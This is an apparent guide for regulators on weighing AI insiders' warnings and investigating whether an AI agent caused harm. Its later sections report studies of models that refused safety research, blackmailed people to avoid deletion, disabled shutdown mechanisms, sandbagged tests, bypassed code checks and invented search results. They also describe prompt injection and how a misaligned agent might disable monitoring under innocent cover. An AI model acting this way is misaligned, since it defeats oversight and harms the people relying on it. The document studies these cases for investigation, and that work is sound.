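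AI insiders with similar access also give very different estimates of extinction risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The two forecasts don't cover quite the same thing, but inside access has not led the forecasters to similar estimates.

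The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) calls predictions of extinction impossible to test. A regulator can't test for the extinction itself, but it can ask the forecaster what they expect to see in the next twelve months if they are right, and then check. It can also ask what they saw at work that led them to the forecast, because the answer may include an event that somebody can investigate now.

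Hearsay deserves more attention than it usually gets. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reports from US companies and found that managers confirmed second-hand reports more often than first-hand ones. One likely reason is that many first-hand reports concern personal disputes, where it is one person's word against another's. The finding doesn't make hearsay better evidence than a first-hand account of the same event, so the regulator should still look for whoever saw it.

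### Signs of credibility

Direct access shows that the insider could have known what they claim. But large companies divide up their work, so a person can work near the people who made a decision and still hear only a garbled version of it. Access can also make an insider seem credible on subjects they know little about. For example, an engineer who maintained the agent's connection to the switches may not know how the supplier trained the agent.

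Checkable detail is a better sign. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Galit Nahari and colleagues found that liars gave fewer details that an investigator could verify, presumably because they didn't want to be caught. But true details may not support the claim itself, since the engineer would know the substations and passwords even if the account were false.

Neil Brewer and colleagues found in 1999 that contradictions in eyewitnesses' statements were only weakly related to the statements' overall accuracy, although people expect an honest witness to tell the same story every time. Honest witnesses remember new details and forget others, while someone with a prepared story can repeat it word for word. A regulator should worry more about a story that changes to fit each new finding.

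If an insider loses a job or forfeits shares by speaking out, that is evidence that they are sincere, but not that they are right. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that an insider is reliable, a 25% chance that they are lying and a 25% chance that they are honestly mistaken. If the insider's sacrifice rules out lying, the chance that they are reliable rises to 67%, and the chance that they are mistaken rises to 33%. The sacrifice may also make a mistake harder to correct, because someone who has given up a career over a belief has a strong reason to keep believing it. And the loss may be smaller than it looks if the insider gains fame, a new job or a reward.

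A grievance makes an insider more likely to invent an accusation, but it does not prove the accusation false, and it may be a result of having told the truth. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies. Among the employees they could identify as having exposed a fraud, 82% said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. A regulator that dismissed every insider with a grievance would therefore dismiss most of the truthful ones, so it should find out whether the warning or the grievance came first.

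Willingness to answer questions is a good sign if the questioner knows the subject and can follow up. Refusal is a weaker sign of dishonesty than it seems, because a lawyer may have advised silence or a contract may forbid the answer. A confident manner is almost useless as evidence. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which more than 24,000 participants tried to tell lies from truth without special help, and the participants were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

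### How often investigators confirm reports

NAVEX runs reporting hotlines for thousands of employers and publishes the share of reports that the employers' investigators confirm in whole or in part. In recent years the median employer has confirmed a little over 40%. Employers confirm about half of reports from people who give their names and about a third of anonymous ones. The investigators may prefer to find nothing, since they work for the employers, and more than half of the reports concern matters such as harassment and discrimination.

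Official programmes measure different things, so their figures vary enormously:

- The US Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal employees, refers a small minority to the head of the agency concerned, after deciding that they are substantially likely to be true. The agencies then confirm most of those at least partly. That high rate reflects the filtering.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. A reward normally requires penalties above $1 million and can take years, so most useful tips never earn one. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips.
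- The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) formally upholds only a few percent of whistleblowers' complaints, although it settles many more. But these are complaints that an employer retaliated, and the original warning may be true even if the retaliation complaint fails.

"Unsubstantiated" normally means that investigators did not find enough evidence. Suppose 60 of 100 reports are true and investigators confirm 45 of them. Then 15 of the 55 unsubstantiated reports, or 27%, are true. Now suppose anonymous reports are true just as often, but investigators confirm only 35 of the 60 because they cannot ask follow-up questions. The substantiation rate falls to 35%, close to the real figure for anonymous reports, even though the reports are just as accurate. Some of the real gap in substantiation rates may come from careless or malicious anonymous reports, but the rates alone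 can't show how much.

Hotline reports are right about 45% of the time, but it would also be a mistake to apply that rate to the engineer's report, because hotlines mostly receive accusations of common kinds of misconduct. The engineer's word would raise the probability of an accusation with a prior of 20% to 43%, but it raised the probability of the accusation against the agent only from 1% to 2.9%.

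### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for companies under so much pressure to compete, but did not call it fake.

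Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. This is good evidence that he was not trying to raise Anthropic's value by making its technology sound powerful. He still held shares in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how accusing both companies would have helped him. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that it would. His charge against Anthropic therefore rested heavily on a forecast, and someone inventing a scandal would probably not have volunteered that.

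Coxon also claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Hubinger quickly supported this, writing that Coxon was correct and putting the chance at more than 10%, though within the next decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". These replies confirm what some people at Anthropic believe. They are much weaker evidence that the belief is right, because the three men worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments.

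Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. A regulator should give this more weight than any of the percentages, because Hubinger leads that work and should know whether there is a plan, and because the admission does not help his employer.

Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council on 5 October, forecasting that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) quotes him calling the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes", a judgement that depends partly on the forecast. But he also told the council that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". An inspector could test that within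 days by sampling code changes at random and checking who reviewed each one, for how long, and how many planted errors the reviewers caught. Gioino reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was, and the council might have learned more by asking how they review their code.

### David Robinson

David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, after three and a half years at the company, where he led work on the safety reports for 12 launches. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this approach was becoming too dangerous as AI grew more capable, and that AI companies should adopt the layered backups and slow planning used at nuclear power plants. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns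 of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

The journalist Josh Marshall finds Robinson unusually credible. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), Marshall explains that Robinson joined OpenAI as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and came to think he could not rule it out. A change of mind like this is better evidence than the same opinion from someone who always held it. Marshall also wonders whether anyone could work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions, so Robinson may have been influenced by his colleagues as well as by what he saw.

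Robinson was not a programmer or data scientist. His job was to explain the technical teams' work to outsiders, so much of his technical knowledge must have come from those teams. But he knew first-hand how the safety reports were put together, and a regulator should start there. A general claim like "the culture is broken" is hard to check, so the regulator could ask, for each of the 12 launches, how long testers had the final version, whether any test was unfinished at release, and whether a manager overruled an objection. OpenAI's own messages and release records would then support or undermine Robinson's charge.

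*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. All of this could be true and Robinson could still be right about the previous three years. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. This is evidence that failed tests can stop a launch, though it shows little about what happens when test results are less clear.

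### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the same time. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported allegations that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

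The researchers disputed this, and each gave a different account:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, whose staff helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he said, and OpenAI gave him no further details.
- Wang said that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of OpenAI's own IT error, and reported it within minutes.
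- Balesni had worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

Wang's and Balesni's accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that Koch, a campaigner for AI whistleblowers, wrote with Turner and another advocate. It argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so, but nobody outside the company has established what the researchers shared or whether OpenAI had authorised it.

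On 9 October OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specific reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its corporate interests. Neither side has published enough to settle what the motive was.

The events are easier to check than the motive. OpenAI's mail server should show when Wang opened the email, and her report to the company should be timestamped. METR has its own copies of Korbak's messages, which investigators could compare with his written duties. They could also ask whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches. If it had tolerated the same conduct from staff who did not work on safety, Balesni's explanation would be much more likely. Companies often have good reasons not to discuss former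 employees in public, but OpenAI could show the evidence to a neutral investigator if the three agreed.

The researchers said that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, an investigator who interviews its staff now has to consider that some may be saying less than they know.

### What the law protects

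An insider does not have to be right to have legal protection, but they do need a reasonable basis for what they report. This is how the main rules compare:

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks | Present and former workers, contractors and some others who learn of a breach through work | Present and former employees and contractors |
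| What they must reasonably believe | The information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The information was true when they reported it, and concerns a breach of the Act | The information shows a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public only in limited cases | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

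SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, as Kodama and Chen explain. Other employees in California have a more general protection if they report a breach of any law to a government agency or testify about one at a public hearing, but it doesn't clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

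The EU's whistleblower directive became enforceable for reports about the AI Act in August 2026. It covers people with contracts under EU law, so it does little for most researchers in San Francisco. Motive doesn't affect protection, so a worker with a grudge is protected the same as anyone else. Workers can also go public under the directive if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives a public authority information about systemic risks from their models.

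*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in US federal law. Workers in aviation, nuclear power and food safety have their own federal protections, but AI workers had to fit their warnings into laws on matters such as securities fraud. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that their contracts required the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would stop employers from using contracts to waive whistleblowers' rights. It would also let a whistleblower go to federal court if the Department of Labor took more than 180 days to decide a complaint. Delay is a serious problem under the aviation law. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, who had reported safety problems at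 Boeing. He gave his deposition three years later and died by suicide before it was finished.

Confidentiality agreements can deter people even where the law overrides them. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the attorney general or a federal authority, but it doesn't give them a right to send company documents to a journalist or a nonprofit such as METR. Similarly, US trade secrets law protects someone who gives a secret to an official or a lawyer in confidence, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. Many insiders don't know these rules. One AI employee whom Wilson and colleagues quote believed that using a government channel would have breached their confidentiality agreement.

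An institution that wants to hear from insiders should publish a page explaining who may report to it and what they may disclose. For example, an AI developer's employee in California might have clearer protection if they reported to the attorney general or a federal authority and asked that office to contact the state electricity regulator than if they reported to the regulator directly.

### How to hear an insider

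1. Protect the person first. Before asking about the failure, the regulator should tell the engineer who will learn their name and give them time to see an independent lawyer. The engineer worked for an electricity network, so SB 53's special protection for developers' staff would not apply, but more general laws might. The engineer is also a possible suspect, since their password may still have worked. The interviewer must not promise immunity and should say so. The network should cancel the password at once, which also protects the engineer from blame for anything that happens later.

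2. Take the account before other people shape it. In an experiment by Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003), pairs of witnesses saw different films of the same event without knowing that the films differed. Of those who discussed it afterwards, 71% reported at least one detail they could have got only from their partner. The engineer should first tell the whole story without interruption. The interviewer can then go through it and ask of each statement whether the engineer saw it, heard it or worked it out. If the network had not yet announced that its log server was wiped, the interviewer should ask how the engineer knew. The answer may lead to a colleague who saw more, or to the engineer's own access.

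3. Keep back some of the evidence. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) trained Swedish police recruits to ask about a suspect's movements before revealing what they already knew. The trained recruits told liars from truth-tellers 85% of the time, and untrained ones 56%. The regulator could ask when the engineer last logged in before mentioning that it has the login records.

4. Ask what record would confirm the account and what record would refute it. Most people who received SEC rewards had first raised the problem inside their company, so the engineer may have done so too. An email that warned about the agent before the dismissal would show that the dismissal didn't prompt the accusation, though the engineer could still have been wrong. The regulator should get the email from the network's server, or from whoever received it, because the engineer could have altered their own copy. It should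 also ask what the engineer would expect to find if the agent were innocent. If every possible finding would count as proof of guilt, the account is much less useful.

5. Have an independent expert test the technical claim. Suppose the engineer says that the agent opens switches when a sensor sends old readings. An expert who doesn't know who made the accusation could run the same version of the agent on a simulated network and feed it old readings. If a guilty agent would show this fault 80% of the time and an innocent one 10%, finding the fault raises the probability that the agent caused the failure from 2.9% to about 20%. Not finding it lowers the probability to 0.7%. The regulator can also warn the three other networks about the fault without deciding whether to believe the engineer.

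6. Record dissent. Each official should write down how likely they think the account is, and why, before hearing what the others think. If one gives the engineer a 20% chance of being reliable and another 80%, the minister should see both figures and both reasons. The officials should also write down what would change their minds. If the missing email turns up a month later, nobody then has to rely on memory to know whose view it supports.

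## Working out what caused the harm

The engineer in the electricity example has given the regulator one explanation of the blackout. An investigation that starts from a single explanation often settles on it, because most evidence fits several explanations and so seems to support whichever came first. Before going further, the regulator should list the other possible causes and work out what evidence each would have left.

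### Six explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| An AI acted against its instructions | In a copy of its reasoning that it could not alter, the agent notes that its operators have forbidden it to cut the supply, then cuts it |
| An AI made a mistake | Copies of the agent cut the supply when they receive the same out-of-date sensor reading, and stop when the reading is correct |
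| A person misused an AI | Somebody sent the agent an instruction to cut the supply, or hid one in a document it read |
| A person did it and blamed an AI | The commands sent in the agent's name came from an employee's laptop |
| Ordinary software or equipment failed | A recorder inside the equipment shows the switches opening before anyone or anything sent a command |
| Somebody invented the event | Customers' meters and neighbouring networks show no loss of power |

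These observations would be strong evidence but not proof, since an attacker could fake some of them. Nobody disputes that the power failed, so the engineer can't have invented the whole event, but they could have invented part of it. For example, the three other networks may never have installed the agent.

Several explanations can also be true at once. A worn switch may have started the failure, the agent may have misread the situation and cut off a much larger area, and an employee may have wiped the logs to hide poor maintenance. The regulator should therefore ask separately what started the failure, what made it last nine hours and what wiped the server.

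Choosing the wrong explanation leads to the wrong repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which false information planted in agents' shared memory looked like misalignment. An operator who diagnosed misalignment might retrain the model and leave the false information in the shared memory.

For each important action, investigators can also record how much of it came from the user. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests four labels: the user directly asked for the action, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it unprompted, or nobody can tell. These labels help investigators separate misuse from other causes, but an action the agent started unprompted could still be a mistake.

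### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but US intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there. The Soviet explanation was plausible because people can catch anthrax from infected animals. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, took it seriously for years.

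The security services confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1993 they and their colleagues published findings on 42 victims, whose chests showed the kind of damage that inhaled anthrax causes. This was strong evidence that the victims had not been infected by eating meat, but it did not show where the spores had come from.

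Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They identified 77 patients, including the 66 who had died, and asked families and friends where they had lived and worked. Most of the patients had spent their days in a narrow strip that ran from the laboratory to the city's southern edge, about four kilometres away. Farm animals had died in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres from the laboratory. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, two days before the first people fell ill.

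The map showed that the victims had lived and worked in a line downwind of a laboratory. Bad meat could have killed as many people, but it would not explain that pattern. The map was also hard to fake, because it combined families' memories with weather records kept for other purposes.

Meselson's team published the map in November 1994, more than fifteen years after the deaths. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had already blamed the military in 1992, but he had political reasons to discredit the Soviet government. The map gave people who distrusted him a reason to believe the military was responsible.

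The map doesn't show why the spores escaped. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in 1999 that workers had failed to replace a filter, but he had heard this from others. It is also unclear why none of the known patients was younger than 24. A correct explanation can leave some facts unexplained, so one such gap should not be enough to reject it.

The regulator could make a similar map of the blackout, showing when each substation lost power and which ones the agent controlled. If the agent controlled none of the first substations to lose power, it probably didn't start the blackout.

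### The outages of November 2026

Within about a week in November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines, the software company Workday and the National Security Agency. Another hit the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours.

When the flights stopped, many people were quick to blame a new AI tool at the FAA (Sabin, 2026, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*). Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, describes a Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes that mentioned "an AI takeover" as one possible cause of a disaster that was predicted for 17 November but did not happen.

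The official explanations were much more ordinary. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that neither AI nor agents had caused its outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government said there was "zero" sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

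These explanations came from the organisations that had failed, so they deserve some caution. The FAA's was the easiest to check because it became very specific. On 1 December its head told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through despite a flaw in the fibre-optic line, according to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The resulting flood of messages disrupted radar and communications at 17 control centres. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, agreed about the flood but blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither explanation involves AI. Investigators took 18 days to get this far, with full access to the equipment and no suspicion that it was deceiving them.

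AI did play an indirect part in at least one outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language. AI had helped researchers find those flaws. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites experts who thought that patches like these had caused most of the failures. The phrase "AI-driven outage" could mean either that AI found a flaw and somebody's repair went wrong or that an AI shut down the NSA's network, which are very different claims.

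Much of the suspicion came from the timing, but a cluster of outages is only weak evidence of a hidden attacker or a rogue AI. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages had no connection, but a coincidence like this is probably fairly ordinary. Suppose that outages big enough for the national news happen independently, at an average of two a week. The chance of seven or more in a given week is about 0.45%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 21%. Real outages are also not fully independent, since many organisations were hurrying to patch the same flaws, and this makes clusters more likely.

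AI could still have been the cause in some of these cases. Microsoft did not explain what its network fix was for, and outsiders have not examined its systems. But people had concluded that AI was the cause before there was any direct evidence for it, and a regulator who shares their suspicion will start with too high a prior on AI.

### What investigators can examine

In the electricity example, the three levels of access that Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish would work like this:

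| Access | What investigators can do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, its training data and its logs | Compare the model with earlier versions, look for training examples behind the behaviour, examine its internal activity | Whether training or tampering made the agent likely to cut the supply |
| Logs only, including instructions, documents and commands | Reconstruct what the agent read and did, and rerun the parts they control | Whether a false reading or hidden instruction came before the command, but not what in the model made it respond that way |
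| Inputs and outputs only | Send the agent test messages and study its answers | Whether it behaves dangerously now, but usually not whether the cause lies in the model or in something it read |

Access is often less complete than this. A supplier might provide the model but not the training data, or logs with the instructions removed. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer, because the methods for tracing a behaviour to training data are approximate in large models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat them as indicators, not proof, of a cause. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework across a range of real investigations.

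The model alone may be less useful than the logs. If the agent cut the supply because of one false reading, the model would be unchanged, and investigators could study it for months without learning what the agent had read.

The chips' working memory is the first evidence to disappear. The agent's messages to other programs and the memory of the server running the agent last only slightly longer. Logs come next, if anyone kept them. The documents the agent consults and its stored notes usually last longer than logs, but people or the agent may change them. The model and its training data last longest.

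This order is awkward for the victim, because the network can capture the shortest-lived evidence only if it set up recording before the failure. On the first day, the regulator should at least ask the network to copy the agent's documents and notes, and ask whoever holds the model to keep that exact version. The regulator should also save any web pages the agent had read, because a page containing a malicious instruction may change or disappear before anyone investigates (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026).

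Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that developers and the companies using their agents should keep:

- **Activity logs.** These should cover everything that goes into and comes out of each part of the system, including the user's requests, the material the agent read, its reasoning and its actions. Each entry needs a time and a label that identifies the model and the session.
- **System documentation and access.** Investigators need the exact version and settings, a history of changes, and in serious cases a secure way to run the same system again. The history can show whether the trouble began with an update.
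- **Information about tools.** A tool is anything the agent can use to act, such as a browser or, here, the controls of a switch. The records should show what each tool allowed, who gave the agent access, what state the tool was in before and after, and any errors.

The tool records could settle what caused a blackout. An agent's log may show that it sent a harmless command, while the switch's own records show that the switch was already in the wrong position. Sidhu and colleagues also propose keeping records of the organisation's decisions, such as who approved a change to the agent's permissions. Without those, an inquiry might blame the agent for using a power that a manager should never have given it.

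### Finding out why a model acted

Investigators can put an exact copy of an AI back in the same situation and change one thing, which they cannot do with a human suspect.

Suppose investigators restore the agent's exact version, connect it to a simulated network with the same instructions and readings, and run it 100 times. It cuts the supply in 40 runs. When they replace an out-of-date sensor reading with a correct one, it cuts the supply in two runs out of 100, so the old reading seems to cause most of the behaviour. Next they restore the old reading and add a clear instruction never to cut the supply without approval. If the agent obeys, it was probably confused about what it was allowed to do. If it keeps cutting the supply and disables an alarm first, misalignment becomes much more likely.

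Benign explanations are common when researchers look this closely. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, published in July 2026, reviews ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have them:

- Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had treated the material as an attempt to hijack it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts.
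- Models from the Claude 4.5 family refused to help with some safety research, possibly because they took the requests for attempts to get around their safeguards.
- Claude Mythos Preview used methods its users would not have approved of, apparently through excessive eagerness to finish the task.
- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in tests that it often took for puzzles or harmless simulations.
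- Models disabled a mechanism that would shut them down, because they were unsure whether to obey the shutdown or finish their maths problems. They stopped when researchers made the priority clear.
- Gemini models recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action, and took it.
- Gemini 3 Pro used tools it had instructions not to use when the permitted one broke. It stopped when researchers told it what to do in that case.
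- Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, cheated by copying test answers into its work. It stopped when it had to note after each step whether it might be doing so.
- DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test, because it had read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to underperform.

In the blackmail case, the prompt told the model to analyse what its situation implied "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". When researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Other researchers found that the sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it blackmailed. So the instruction accounted for most of the blackmail, and a simple explanation based on self-preservation looks wrong. But 18% is still a high rate, and the instruction cannot explain it.

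"Benign" here means the model probably meant no harm, but an agent that will do almost anything to finish a task could still black out a city. The review selected cases that had benign explanations, so it doesn't show what share of alarming behaviour is innocent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly cheated, and METR has documented dozens of other deliberate cases. A regulator should look for an innocent explanation first but shouldn't assume there is one.

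*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the review, set up six situations in which models behaved badly. The researchers first read the chain of thought for possible motives, then tested each one by changing the situation. They could not look up the true motive, so they relied on agreement between the results of several different experiments.

In one situation, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software and save its work. The software already contained many errors, so the check blocked the model from saving. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, although its instructions ruled this out. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

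The researchers reasoned that if Kimi was avoiding tedious work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors, and it did. They also asked it what someone else in that position should do. It never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not simply misunderstood the task. To find out whether Kimi was hiding the shortcut, they let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. If it was, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating, but it did not.

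They concluded that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. This is reasonable, but it only weakly rules out misalignment, because the model may have found the choice of review confusing or noticed that it was in a test.

Experiments like these can give misleading results. If two sensors both gave old readings and either alone was enough to mislead the agent, correcting only one would change nothing, and investigators might wrongly rule out the sensors. Changing the record of what the agent did earlier can also change its behaviour. *Why did my model do that* traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to its tendency to stay consistent with a record of its past behaviour that the researchers had made up. A rerun that starts from a falsified transcript could mislead investigators too, because the agent may be acting to stay consistent with the false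 record.

How much the agent's behaviour varies between runs also helps identify the cause. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systematic pursuit of a wrong goal from incoherent failure, in which a model's actions serve no goal. If the agent goes wrong in 40 runs and cuts the same line every time, the failure has a consistent cause, which could be a wrong goal or a false reading. If it does something different and pointless each time, a hidden plan is much less likely.

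Many incidents will be impossible to rerun properly. Investigators need the full transcript, a copy of the files and the same model. The agent may also have used outside services that have since changed. Investigators could use another AI to imitate those services, but its replies may differ from the real ones in ways that matter. Rare behaviour is also hard to reproduce. If the agent cuts the supply once in 1,000 runs, investigators who do 100 runs have a 90% chance of never seeing it. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

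A capable misaligned model would be harder to catch, because it could wait for occasions when its actions had an innocent explanation. An agent trying to reduce supervision might disable monitoring only during repairs, when a mistake would be easy to believe. No single incident would then prove much, but a series of them might. Suppose honest mistakes would reduce monitoring half the time and increase it the other half. The chance that ten independent honest mistakes would all reduce monitoring is about one in a thousand. This is a good reason to collect minor incidents, including those with convincing excuses, from all the networks that use the agent.

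### Comparing the explanations

Intelligence services compare explanations using a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) describes as the standard training text for intelligence analysts. Analysts put the explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer also told them to ask whether somebody had planted the evidence.

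It helps to look for evidence that conflicts with some of the explanations, because evidence that fits all of them is useless for choosing between them. For example, any of the suspects could have wiped the log server. The wiping feels incriminating because people interpret it through the engineer's story.

The method has done poorly in controlled tests. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their initial view, but only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or work as they liked. The analysts assigned to the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

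Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami reported in 2018 that trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but untrained analysts were slightly more accurate about the probabilities. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts helped much more, reducing the average error by 61%.

The method can mark evidence as "inconsistent" whether it is slightly surprising or nearly impossible, a difference that probabilities preserve. Suppose that after hearing the engineer, the regulator gives a 2.9% probability that the agent caused the failure, 60% that an ordinary fault did, and about 37% that a person did. Then a recorder shows that the switches opened on command. The regulator would expect this in 90% of cases if the agent or a person was responsible, but in only 5% if the equipment had failed. The probability of an ordinary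 fault therefore falls to about 8%, while the probability that a person was responsible rises to 86% and the probability that the agent was responsible rises to 6.7%.

This calculation also shows why "the equipment was fine, so it must have been the AI" is a bad argument. Ruling out an equipment fault raises the probability of every remaining explanation by the same factor, so the agent is still much less likely to be the cause than the leading alternative.

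The regulator should use the table to decide what evidence to look for next, then average the probabilities that its officials wrote down separately. AI could help search the records, but it needs supervision here too. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) reports that language models tend to settle on a plausible failure before they have explored all the evidence, especially when the logs are long and scattered.

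### Stating how sure the investigators are

Investigators of cyberattacks have dealt with fakes and missing records for decades. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree and involves several questions: how the attack worked, what the attackers did, and who was responsible and why. Investigators may be nearly certain how a program broke into a network but have little idea who paid for it, and a single overall confidence rating would hide that difference.

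Forged clues can also make the evidence for an explanation look stronger than it is. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged one of the most convincing traces. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A technical clue should count for less if an attacker could easily have copied it and had a reason to.

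A regulator should also state probability and confidence separately. It can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because further research is unlikely to change the figure. It should be less confident in a 50% estimate that the agent sent a command, because one new log could move that to 5% or 95%. Under US intelligence standards, analysts are not supposed to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

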